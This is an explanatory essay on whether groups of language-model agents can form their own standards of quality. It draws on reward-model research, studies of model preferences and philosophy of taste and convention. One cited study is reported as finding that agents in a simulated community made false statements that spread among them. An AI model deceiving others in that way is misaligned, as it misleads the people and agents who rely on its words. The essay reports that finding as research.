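# Whether societies of language-model agents can develop their own standards of quality

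## The question, and where a language model's judgements of quality come from

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can judge work as well as produce it. Given two poems or two research plans, a model will say which is better and usually give reasons. Nearly all of that ability comes from text people have written and ratings they have given to models' answers. It is an open question whether a group of models, working alongside one another for a long time, could develop a standard of quality that none of them had at the start. A standard of quality is, roughly, a shared basis for judging how good work is that applies to new cases and that members of the group use to correct those who depart from it.

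Suppose someone sets a hundred copies of one model to write and review poems for a year. In the first week, all the copies praise similar poems, for example rhymed lyrics about the seasons that end on a consoling thought. By the end of the year, they favour bare lists of the objects in a room, which none of them praised at the start, and mark down any poem that explains itself. The copies may have developed this taste themselves. It may also have been latent in the model and emerged only after enough poems, or a phrase in the instructions may have pushed every copy the same way. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know what the copies started with.

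### How a model acquires its preferences

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust billions of numerical weights until the network predicts the next piece of text well across a vast collection of documents. The collection includes book reviews, marked essays and arguments about whether a film was any good, so to predict it well the network has to learn much about what people praise and the terms they use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists web text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data, so some of what a new model learns has already passed through older models.

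A pretrained network will continue a bad poem as readily as a good one. To steer it towards the good ones, developers collect external preference data: human ratings, choices, citations or votes from which a model can learn to judge. Often this takes the form of a paired choice, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. Anthropic engages crowd workers for this "preference selection" through outside platforms. From many thousands of picks, developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score r, on the assumption that

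P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance rises to 73%, and if it scores two points higher, to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A reward model therefore ranks answers without setting a score above which an answer is good.

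The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the result that this procedure approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r),

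where β sets how heavily the reward counts. Because the reward multiplies the old probability, the starting point survives in the product. With β at 1, a two-point lead makes an answer about seven times likelier relative to its rival than it was before. If the rival began a thousand times likelier, it remains more than a hundred times likelier. A kind of poem that the pretrained network almost never writes stays rare even when the judge likes it.

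The judge also has a starting point, because developers usually build a reward model out of a pretrained language model. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, by having them score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based judges ranked words about achievement and ability higher, and the Gemma-based judges ranked words about love and friendship higher. In one pair with the same developer and the same preference data, one judge's top answers were variants of "Freedom" and the other's were variants of "Love". When the team trained its own judges on about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs from a larger dataset to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based judges close together, and judges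 built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training data.

Human ratings are slow to gather, so developers also use AI feedback. They write down principles, have a model use them to compare answers, and train on its judgements as they would on human ones. Anthropic has published its principles as a constitution, and says the later training of Opus 5 aimed for behaviour consistent with it.

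*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of feedback on a small scale. Three language models scored 2,000 research ideas against a written rubric that included novelty and feasibility, while two PhD researchers rated the same ideas by how much they liked them. The team then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's scores ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 91% of the time, compared with 92% for the one trained on Gemini's own scores. It agreed with the two researchers 54% and 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Some of this gap comes from the set-up, since only the reward models trained on model ratings also received a literature review. Even so, models from rival companies can agree closely without having interacted, so later agreement among them is weak evidence that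 they have influenced one another.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with a prompt (standing instructions in plain text), usually a memory, and the ability to act or send messages. An agent society is a group of agents that see and respond to one another's outputs over time. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes one such society, the AI Village, in which 27 agents work eight hours a day on goals such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty. They have memory files and their own virtual computers, and they talk in a group chat.

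This kind of agent memory is text. The agent writes notes, and the software adds them to the model's context at a later step without changing the weights. The hundred poets would therefore share identical weights throughout. Unless somebody retrained the model on the notes, poems and reviews, anything that distinguished December's reviews from January's would be in those texts. The copies' inherited prior is the set of preferences they start with, which come from pretraining, later training and the prompt together.

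### A taste supplied from outside

Citations are an unusually clear example of a quality standard supplied from outside the model, because every step from human judgement to model preference is documented. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used scientists' citations to teach a model to recognise and propose promising research. The researchers formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. They paired papers from the same narrow field and roughly the same date, because raw citation counts favour older papers and crowded fields. The more cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total, so 12 against 4 qualifies but 40 against 30 does not. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs.

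The judge reads two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. An attempt scores 1 if the chosen paper has more citations and 0 otherwise, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more probable. The team tested the judge on 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps and counted an answer as right only if it chose the correct paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7% to 82.7%. The judge also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions peer reviewers had scored higher, improving from 76.8% to 88.5%, although its training contained no reviews. It had therefore learned something broader than how to predict citation counts.

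Much of what Tong and colleagues call scientific taste came from the model's earlier training. Before it was trained on any pairs, the model already agreed with the citation record on seven pairs in ten. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% without this training.

The idea generator had to be trained differently, because a paper that has not been written has no citations. The generator reads a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a batch of follow-up ideas. A small version of the judge compares every pair of ideas in the batch, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After the larger of two generators was trained on 4,000 such papers, a panel of three other language models preferred its ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

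Tong and colleagues also ran the same training with a judge that had not been trained on citation pairs, and the generator still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from optimising against preferences the small judge already had, and the rest came from the citations. The panel was also made up of language models with inherited preferences of their own. Nobody has carried out the proposed studies.

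The team calls the whole method reinforcement learning from community feedback. The community consists of human scientists, who spent decades reading and building on one another's work. The model received the outcome as a finished table of winners and losers. To develop its own standard, an agent society would have to generate such a record itself.

A citation table also averages over people who disagree. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum algorithms researchers to each make 15 choices between research proposals. Their method scores each proposal on the same six criteria for everyone, including novelty, generality and depth, then learns how a particular researcher turns those scores into a choice. Some researchers shown the same pair chose different proposals. A group's taste could likewise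 change without any new criteria if its members began to weigh the existing ones differently.

### What models prefer before they interact

Choices between films can reveal a model's inherited prior without any special training or other agents present. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) repeatedly asked eight models, a smaller and a larger one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, which of two films they preferred. The 200 films consisted of 80 that critics revere but few people have seen, 80 box-office hits that critics' lists leave out, and 40 with both critical and box-office success. Each model made 20,000 choices.

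Jee and Shaw used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons, to turn the choices into a strength π for each film. Film i beats film j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). If r is the logarithm of π, this probability equals sigmoid(r_i − r_j), which is the same as the reward-model formula. A language model's film ranking can therefore be read as a reward function implicit in its choices.

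All eight models chose the critically acclaimed but obscure films over the box-office hits in most direct comparisons, from 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% for GPT-5.4. The typical hit had about twelve times as many IMDb votes as the typical acclaimed film, so models that simply echoed whatever people talk about most should have favoured the hits.

Jee and Shaw separated acclaim from visibility by using the number of IMDb votes as a proxy for public attention and IMDb users' ratings as a measure of popular liking. Before these adjustments, films with both kinds of success ranked slightly above the critics' films. Adjusting for votes put the critics' films ahead. Adjusting for ratings as well removed most of the penalty on the box-office hits, so much of what looks like a highbrow dislike of blockbusters matches the lower ratings that ordinary viewers give those films. The estimates still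 imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations in favour of a critics' film over a hit from the same era with the same number of votes and the same rating.

In all four families, the larger model favoured the critics' films more strongly than the smaller one did, by 7 to 17.5 percentage points. This may be because larger models know more about obscure films. That explanation fits the OpenAI and Mistral models, whose preference for famous acclaimed films over hits barely changed with size. It fits the Anthropic and Alibaba models less well, because their preference for famous acclaimed films also rose with size. Whatever the cause, on this evidence a society of larger models would start out with tastes closer to the critics'.

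Rankings stayed much the same when Jee and Shaw replaced "prefer" with "like more" or "closer to your taste" (correlations around 0.85), but when they asked for a recommendation to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. Changing one sentence in a prompt can therefore produce what looks like a change of taste, even without a society of agents. The study covers only films, identified by title and year in English, and it cannot show whether the leaning comes from critics' prose in pretraining or from the people who later rated the model's answers.

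### Why the question arises

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led self-driving work at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models "don't really have culture right now" and that this was one of the things holding them back (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Patel had suggested that models get culture without extra effort, because developers can train each new one on the same text or on an older model's outputs. Karpathy agreed only in part. He said models lacked the habit of leaving written records for one another. In the simplest case, a model would keep a giant scratchpad and edit it as it worked. He also imagined models writing books that other models might find inspiring or shocking, and asked, "Why can't an LLM write a book for the other LLMs?"

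He attributed the absence to immaturity, comparing the models of the time to gifted schoolchildren. Models have improved a great deal since, and the agents in the AI Village already share documents and a chat. But models that write a library for one another also need a way to decide which books are worth keeping. So far, people have supplied it through their prose, ratings and citations.

There are three views on whether agents could develop their own standards of quality. The first is that social interaction creates tastes, so agents that imitate, criticise and compete with one another should form new ones. The second is that agent societies only amplify what their models inherited. Shalizi and Farrell (2026) take a similar position in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, where they call agents "animated storybooks of structured human cultural knowledge". The third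 is that present agents barely influence one another, so a hundred poet agents would have much the same tastes after a year together as a single one would have had alone.

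## What a standard of quality is

By December the hundred poet agents might agree about every poem they review and still have no standard of quality. They might like the same things, follow a convention, vote for whatever already has the most votes, or repeat a habit from training. Any of these would produce agreement, so a researcher who measures only agreement cannot tell them apart from a standard.

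A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, whether or not the chooser thinks others should agree. A standard of quality is stronger because it gives people grounds for correcting each other. Someone who prefers pears to apples has no complaint against people who buy apples, but a reviewer who calls a poem sentimental has a complaint against the poet and any reviewer who accepted the poem.

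### Hume's judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume points out that people treat some judgments of taste as wrong when two works differ enough in quality, even if they otherwise hold that nobody can be wrong about what they like. Hume begins with the reasoning behind that view, which is that a thousand people may have a thousand different feelings about one poem, and since each feeling is real, none is mistaken in the way a belief about the poem's length could be. But anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain.

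Hume's solution is to define the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of true judges, who are rare. A true judge has good sense and a delicate perception of detail, has practised on the art in question, has compared many works, and is free from prejudice. To explain delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Both men had noticed something that was really in the wine. Hume thinks general rules of composition can prove a critic right, as the key did for the kinsmen. The critic can show a doubter a rule at work in poems the doubter already admires, then show that it applies to the poem in dispute.

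This also separates a standard from a popularity ranking, which only counts what people chose. Hume accepts that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular, but he expects the popularity to end once later generations or foreigners read the poems. People who hold a standard can therefore say that the ranking is wrong. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations does not fit cleanly into either category. It can prefer an obscure paper to a famous one, but its training scored every such choice as an error.

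Hume saw that his answer could be circular, with good poems defined as the ones good judges praise and good judges as the people who praise good poems. He replied that whether a critic has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This reply works better for some of his qualifications than for others. Anyone can check whether a critic is related to the poet, but a critic's experience in comparing works is harder to check, because Hume wanted critics to know the superior works, and somebody must already have picked those out.

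An agent society could fall into the same circle. If the agents choose reviewers who praised what the society already praises, the reviewers will certify whatever the society happened to like first. It would be better to test reviewers on something with a known answer, such as whether they notice that a stanza has come from a different poem.

Hume thought that judges discover the standard rather than invent it. In his view, certain qualities please because of how human minds work, and critics converge when nothing interferes. Copies of one model are far more alike than people are, so by Hume's reasoning they should reach the same verdicts without any help from one another. His account is therefore close to the view that agent societies only amplify what their models inherited. But Hume also thought that no standard could decide between some preferences. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace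 at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume finds no fault in any of these choices, so a group can have a standard without agreeing on everything.

### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in 1969. Suppose two people want to have dinner together and do not mind whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same restaurant and 0 if they do not. Both restaurants solve the problem equally well, and once each person expects the other at Luigi's, neither has a reason to go anywhere else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, Lewis counts a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention when:

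1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects the others to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about how their actions might combine;
4. everyone wants general conformity, as long as at least all but one conform;
5. there is some incompatible regularity that everyone would have wanted in the same way, had at least all but one conformed to that.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the naming game, players earn a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. Agents that settle on a shared name come close to having a convention in this sense.

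The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, but people do not usually think of their standards of quality as arbitrary. The December poets would deny that consoling rhymes would be just as good if most of the others went back to them. But they could be wrong. Tyler Burge, objecting to Lewis, imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still a convention. A taste for bare lists could likewise begin by accident and come to seem inevitable, so whether the agents call it arbitrary is weak evidence of whether it is a convention.

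Watching what members do when everyone else changes is more informative. A driver who stays on the left when all the other drivers in the country move to the right is making a mistake. But if all the other poets go back to consoling rhymes, a poet who holds the December standard has reason to think the others have got worse.

Few real standards will be entirely conventional or entirely free of convention. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that almost everything is at least slightly conventional. A sonnet's fourteen lines are largely a convention, but readers who accept that convention still argue about whether a sonnet's ending is good.

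A convention also doesn't have to involve blame. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences and his own, and so invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert objected that this tendency is not part of what a convention is, since rational people could follow one of Lewis's conventions without seeing it as a norm or trying to enforce it. A standard of quality, by contrast, includes correction in its definition.

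### Habits and the internal point of view

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how a group that has a rule differs from a group whose members all do the same thing. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he describes subjects who each obey a king, and compares them to people who each go to the tavern on Saturday nights. The members of each group behave alike, but none of them needs a view about what the others ought to do. A hundred agents prompted to mark down texts for using adverbs are in the same position. Each follows its own instructions, and their agreement does not depend on any communication between them.

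According to Hart, a rule also needs what he called the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), lists three ways Hart's social rules differ from habits. Members criticise departures from a rule. They regard this criticism as legitimate, and show this partly by not criticising the critics. They also treat the pattern as a common standard, whereas people can share a habit without noticing it. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart’s Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, illustrates the difference with people crossing a street. Most walk rather than skip, and most use the crosswalk. Someone who skips is merely unusual, but many people would say a jaywalker has done something wrong.

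Accepting a rule in this sense does not require moral approval. People can accept one out of self-interest, tradition or a wish to fit in. Shapiro quotes Hart's description of acceptance as a "standing disposition" to use the pattern as a guide for oneself and as a basis for criticising others. Hart contrasts people who accept the law with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys only to avoid punishment. An agent is a bad man in this sense if it writes bare lists because reviewers reward them and does not object when others write differently.

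A society can contain many agents that only guess what others will reward, but it cannot consist entirely of them. Hart thought a legal system needs at least its officials to accept the rules. Similarly, if every reviewer is only guessing what the others will reward, none of them is making a judgement for the others to guess.

G. J. Warnock raised a well-known problem for Hart's theory with an example from cricket, which later writers moved to baseball. Batters leave the plate after three strikes, and fielders move closer when a weak batter comes up. Spectators criticise departures from either pattern, yet only the first looks like a rule. Kaplan sides with two earlier defenders of Hart, who reply that there is an unspoken rule about fielding as well. Whether or not they are right, fielding is a better model for quality than the three-strikes rule. A fielder who stands too far back plays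 badly without breaking the laws of the game, and a dull poem is bad in much the same way.

### Taste as something learned

Taste is the ability to apply a standard of quality to new work without consulting anyone. In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) denies that taste is a natural gift. He cites surveys in which people's preferences in books, painting and music are closely related to their level of education and less closely to their social origin. He writes that the art lover's eye is "a product of history reproduced by education".

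One of his examples comes from the art historian Michael Baxandall, who studied the contracts for fifteenth-century Italian paintings. The clients were used to judging prices and quantities at a glance, and they valued a painting partly by the cost of its colours, of which gold and ultramarine were the most expensive. Painters put arithmetical and geometrical devices into their pictures to please these clients. Modern museum visitors judge the same pictures by quite different criteria.

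Bourdieu holds that people learn taste mostly through contact with works, much as they learn to recognise faces, and that even professional valuers seldom state the criteria they use. A model's weights likewise contain preferences that nobody wrote down. An agent's stated reasons are therefore an incomplete guide to its taste, so a researcher also has to look at what it chooses.

Bourdieu also ties taste to social rank: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." People place themselves socially by what they admire and what they cannot stand. The book's conclusion, published online as *Classes and Classifications* (1979), shows how rival groups can use the same words to set themselves apart. Critics who write for the more conventional part of the upper class praise plays for their lightness and complain that intellectual theatre is heavy. Intellectual critics draw nearly the same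 contrast, but they see lightness as frivolity and its opposite as depth.

Language models seem to have absorbed less of this social side of taste. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the profiles of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey and had the models say which of 17 kinds of music each person liked. Across 554,940 imitations, the models overstated how many genres people liked and failed to reproduce most of the real links between musical taste and age, class, gender and race. These were 2025 models playing assigned characters, so the result does not show the models' own preferences or what newer models can do. But it suggests that a model can learn what people praise without learning how praise marks a person's social position. For tastes to mark status among agents, the agents may also have to develop social positions.

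Modern art, as Bourdieu describes its history, is perhaps the best human precedent for a group that makes its own standard. He argues that people began to look at works purely for their form only once artists were independent enough to impose their own norms on what they made and on how others looked at it. Patrons and scholars had previously set many of those norms. For agents, the people who write the prompts and supply the ratings are in the patrons' position.

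### Four tests and some hard cases

These accounts suggest four working tests of whether a group has a standard of quality:

1. Its members can rank work they have not seen before.
2. They can condemn work that is popular.
3. They apply the same basis of judgement to their own work.
4. They criticise departures, and those they criticise take the criticism as a reason.

The unseen work has to be different enough that agents cannot match it to something in their notes. Poets who really object to spelling out a poem's meaning in the poem, for example, should be able to apply that objection to a short story.

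When agents condemn something popular, they are applying a standard of quality only if they condemn it for a fault in the work. An agent that dislikes whatever the others like is still judging by the vote count.

The test on the agents' own work is meant to catch Holmes's bad man, so it reveals the most when the agents expect no review. If a poet agent drops its explanatory last lines only when it expects a review, it has learned what the reviewers want but has not adopted the standard as its own.

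Criticism is the hardest of the four to test because developers train models to be helpful, and an obliging agent may give in to any objection. An agent that revises as readily for an empty complaint as for a sound one is just obeying the critic. If an agent treats criticism as a reason, its response should depend on what the critic says, and it should sometimes reject a criticism with an argument that the other agents accept.

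| Case | Ranks unseen work | Can condemn the popular | Covers one's own work | Criticism is a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the left | Only sorts right from wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fashion for green | Roughly | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| A chess engine's evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reviewer who repeats a rubric | Within the rubric | Yes | Not necessarily | Only by appeal to the rubric |
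| A group that all likes one song | No | No | No | No |

Drivers correct one another more harshly than most poets do, and they can apply the rule of keeping left to a new road. But keeping left is correct only because other drivers do it, so it makes no sense to say that nearly everyone in the country is driving on the wrong side.

The fashion for green may not be a convention in Lewis's sense. Wayne Davis objected to Lewis that people do not usually care how others dress, so fashions solve no coordination problem. Followers of the fashion can still rank coats they have never seen, and they may tease a friend who wears brown. But once most people have switched to blue, there is no longer any reason to prefer green. The trendsetters who gave up green because everyone was wearing it found no fault in the coats, although they may seem to be condemning what is popular.

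A chess engine can score positions that have never occurred before, mark down fashionable openings and choose its own moves by the same scores. In these respects it does better than many human critics. Its evaluation is a value function, an internal scoring of outputs or situations that guides what an agent makes, chooses and revises. The engine may change a score after searching further ahead, but not in response to an opponent's argument. Two engines may agree on a score without having corrected each other, and the rules of chess set their aim of winning.

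The reviewer with a rubric is the closest of these cases to a present-day agent with a prompt. A shared rubric can hide much disagreement, since two reviewers could both look for originality and rank the same ten papers in opposite orders. Hume noticed that everyone who speaks a language praises elegance and blames affectation, because praise and blame are part of what the words mean. He also noticed that this agreement disappears when critics turn to particular works.

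Bourdieu opens *Distinction* with a passage by the playwright Paul Claudel about a good pupil who has collected his teachers' phrases in a notebook for twenty years and regards them as his property. A test of the pupil's taste would have to take away the notebook and show him a work with a merit his teachers never mentioned. Likewise, a reviewer who had learned more than the wording of a rubric could judge a work with a merit the rubric omits, and might point out the omission. Even then, the reviewer might only have learned the rubric-writer's standard very well.

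People who like the same song share a preference, but they have nothing to correct until they give reasons that apply to other songs. If they admire the song because its chorus comes late, they can fault another song whose chorus comes too early.

Passing all four tests does not show where a standard came from. Jee and Shaw found that models already prefer films that critics favor to box-office hits, so a model may be able to judge popular work to be bad before it has interacted with another agent.

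### Whether taste needs feeling

The tests concern what agents do, so many philosophers would say that an agent could pass them all and still have no taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Immanuel Kant held that a judgement of taste must rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and must claim to hold for everyone. Hume also placed beauty in the feelings of the person who perceives it. On this view, an agent that feels nothing can predict what a person of taste would say about a poem, but it cannot find the poem beautiful. Similarly, a chemist with no sense of smell could have detected the iron and leather in the kinsmen's wine by analysing it, without tasting them.

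The alternative is a functional reading, on which to have taste is to have the right dispositions to judge, choose and revise. Its defenders can point out that the older view went largely undefended. An Encyclopedia.com entry, also called *Aesthetic Judgment*, notes that Hume and Kant assumed that judgements of beauty come from feeling. Every critic they knew of had feelings, so they had little occasion to ask whether the dispositions could exist without them. Hart also gives the functional reading some support, since he denied that accepting a rule involves any particular feeling of compulsion.

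Velardo and Vallati (2016), in *A General Framework for Describing Creative Agents*, offer a functional definition meant to cover both people and machines. Their evaluation operator takes a work, the agent's constraints and its memory of other works, and returns a verdict of positive, negative or undecidable, with a strength between 0 and 1. They describe a strength of 1 as "a very strong feeling", but in the formalism it is only a number. A separate update operator lets the works an agent encounters change how it evaluates later ones. They distinguish internal constraints, which hardly change during an agent's life, from external ones, which contact with others can alter. In a language-model agent, the fixed weights correspond roughly to the internal constraints and the notes in its memory to the external ones.

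Some evidence suggests that judgements and reported feelings can diverge. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared beauty ratings of 347 images, on a nine-point scale, from three of the leading models of June 2025 with ratings from an earlier study of more than 500 people. The models' average ratings rose almost point for point with the human averages but were about 1.4 points higher. Individual people differed more from one another than from any of the models, partly because a rater who stays near the average opinion will be fairly close to everybody.

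The models' reports of bodily sensations matched people's much less well. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for more beautiful images, with no significant link between beauty and sensations elsewhere in the body. Many of the model set-ups showed no link with the upper abdomen, and reported weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful images. The models have no bodies, so these answers are guesses about how bodies respond and cannot settle whether a model feels anything. But they show that a system can come close to people's average judgments of beauty while getting the accompanying sensations wrong.

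Bourdieu treats the body as part of taste. He thinks people learn taste along with ways of walking, eating and talking, and that their strongest dislikes are visceral. A functional account of agents keeps his idea that taste is a learned disposition but loses most of the role he gives the body.

It also leaves out much of the reason people care about taste. Hume calls a delicate taste the source of the finest enjoyments open to human beings, and he treats pleasure as a check on criticism. He says that if a feature of a poem pleases readers, it cannot be a fault, even if it breaks the critics' rules. Agents that feel no pleasure would lack this check. Unless people or some practical goal supplied another, the agents might have only their own past judgements to check their standard against.

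Nobody knows whether language-model agents feel anything, but researchers can still study whether interaction produced a standard, because they can record rankings, revisions and replies to criticism. Suppose two groups of identical copies spend a year apart, and one comes to mark down poems that explain their own meaning while the other comes to require the explanation. The uncertainty about feeling is the same for both groups, so it does not explain why they differ. A philosopher who thinks taste requires feeling could say that each group has developed a practice of criticism without taste, but would still need to explain how the two practices became opposed.

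## What it means for a standard to arise within a society

If two groups of identical poet agents end the year with opposite rules about whether poems may explain their own meaning, something that happened during the year must account for the difference. But this doesn't show that either group invented its rule. The model may have been capable of generating arguments for both rules from the start, in which case the year's events only determined which one each group used.

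A standard is endogenous if it came from interaction within the society rather than from the designers, the prompts or the training data. This definition covers two very different achievements, sharpening a taste the group already had and finding a new way of judging poems.

### Grades of endogeneity

The smallest effect a society can have on its members' taste is to amplify a preference some of them already hold. Suppose 60 of the 100 poet agents dislike consoling endings in the first week and all 100 dislike them by December. The group has made the taste unanimous without changing what it is for. Models already favour critically acclaimed films over box-office hits, so a society of film reviewers that came to admire only acclaimed films might just have amplified that preference.

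A society can also settle an arbitrary choice. Perhaps no agent cares whether the title goes above or below the poem, but they all come to put it below because the others do. Their interaction has then produced a convention that none of them favoured at first, though they may still judge poems exactly as they did before.

Agents go further when they reweight the criteria they inherited, changing how much each one counts. Suppose they score poems out of ten for music and for exactness, and one poem gets 9 and 4 while another gets 5 and 8. The first poem wins by 7.5 to 5.9 if music counts for 70% of the total, but loses by 7.1 to 5.5 if exactness does. Fan and colleagues found differences of this kind between individual physicists. A society that reweighted its criteria could pass all four tests of a standard, because the new weights would apply to unseen poems and give the agents grounds for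 criticising popular ones.

In the most demanding case, the society develops a new criterion that no agent could state or apply at the start. Judging a painting by its form alone is a possible human example, from Bourdieu's history of art. A fifteenth-century client who valued a painting partly by the cost of its ultramarine would probably not have thought to do this.

"Could state or apply" needs some care with language models, because a fresh copy can apply almost any criterion explained to it in a paragraph. If that means the copy already had the criterion, agents with fixed weights can never form a new one. By that measure people have hardly ever formed new criteria either, since the fifteenth-century client could also have learned to look at form. A more useful test is whether fresh copies state or use the criterion without having seen the society's texts. The answer is still a matter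 of degree, since one in a million reviews by fresh copies might happen to mention the criterion.

### The argument from inheritance

Many people suspect that agents cannot get beyond amplification. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Every judgement an agent makes comes from its weights and its context.
2. The weights encode human taste.
3. The same weights wrote the context.
4. So nothing in the agents' judgements is new.

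The first premise is nearly right, but it leaves out chance. The software usually draws each next word at random from the probabilities the model gives it, so an agent with the same notes may praise a poem on one run and criticize it on another. These draws give identical agents different histories, though the randomness itself adds no preference for one kind of work over another.

The second premise fairly describes where models get their preferences. But human taste varies, and the training text includes critics who admired plain poems and others who despised them. The weights also determine how a model responds to contexts that no person has written, such as ten thousand poetry reviews by copies of itself. Human writing shaped that response, but there is no established human view of such a context for the model to repeat.

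The third premise holds only for a closed society of copies, and even there the designers wrote the prompts. It fails when agents built on different models work together, or when an agent opens a shop and learns what people buy. The weights also don't determine which agent reads which poem first. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) describes agents that began without built-in differences and developed different behaviour and personality types by talking to one another. They also invented hashtags and made false statements, and as these spread, the agents' vocabulary widened. Such differences give the agents in a society something to argue about, though they are not themselves a standard.

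The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. The cells do not move, but a five-cell pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. The rules determine everything the glider does, but they include nothing about gliders, and nobody would find one by examining a single cell. In the same way, the weights, the prompts and the order of events could fully determine a standard that no agent held at the start.

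The inheritance argument also seems to imply that human societies cannot develop their own standards, since people learn to judge poems from parents, teachers and books. Yet human taste has changed. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a version of the argument in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, but they concede that there is a human form of data leakage too. They cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium that theory predicts in coordination games.

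This comparison shows that inheriting a culture doesn't prevent anyone from adding to it, but not that agents do add to it. People have advantages that a hundred copies of one model with fixed weights lack: their brains change as they practise, they start out more varied, and they have bodies that can be bored or delighted by a poem whatever the critics think.

The remaining version of the inheritance view is weaker and more plausible. Agents might in principle be able to form new standards, but every poem and review passes through the same weights, which may keep pulling the group back to what the model already favoured. Experiments can test whether this happens.

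### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of agents play the naming game with letters of the alphabet, none of which was better than another. A typical group had 24 agents and a pool of ten letters. At each step the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.

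Each agent remembered both players' choices and its own score from its last five rounds. The prompt described a two-player game, and the agent had to say which letter "Player 1" should pick. The prompt did not mention a wider group or the changing partners, so the agent had a reason to match its current partner but none to care about general agreement. The software shuffled the list of letters each time so that no letter had the advantage of always coming first.

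All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now old. Every group came to agree on a single letter. This took about 15 population rounds with every model except Llama 2. A population round is as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

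When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A before they had any memories, and their groups settled on A. The groups amplified a preference the agents already had. To find out what interaction adds, the researchers needed a pair of letters that the agents initially chose about equally often, so they recorded thousands of first choices by agents with empty memories. All four models split their choices between Q and M evenly enough that a standard statistical test detected no bias. Llama 3, for example, chose M 2,435 times out of 5,000.

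The team then ran 40 independent groups for each model, all with the same starting conditions. M won in all 40 groups with Llama 3 and in all 40 with Llama 3.1. Forty flips of a fair coin would all match about once in 550 billion attempts. A small undetected preference for M cannot explain the Llama 3 result either, because the first choices leaned slightly towards Q. Ashery and colleagues call this effect collective bias, meaning that a group settles on one option more often than its members' individual choices would predict.

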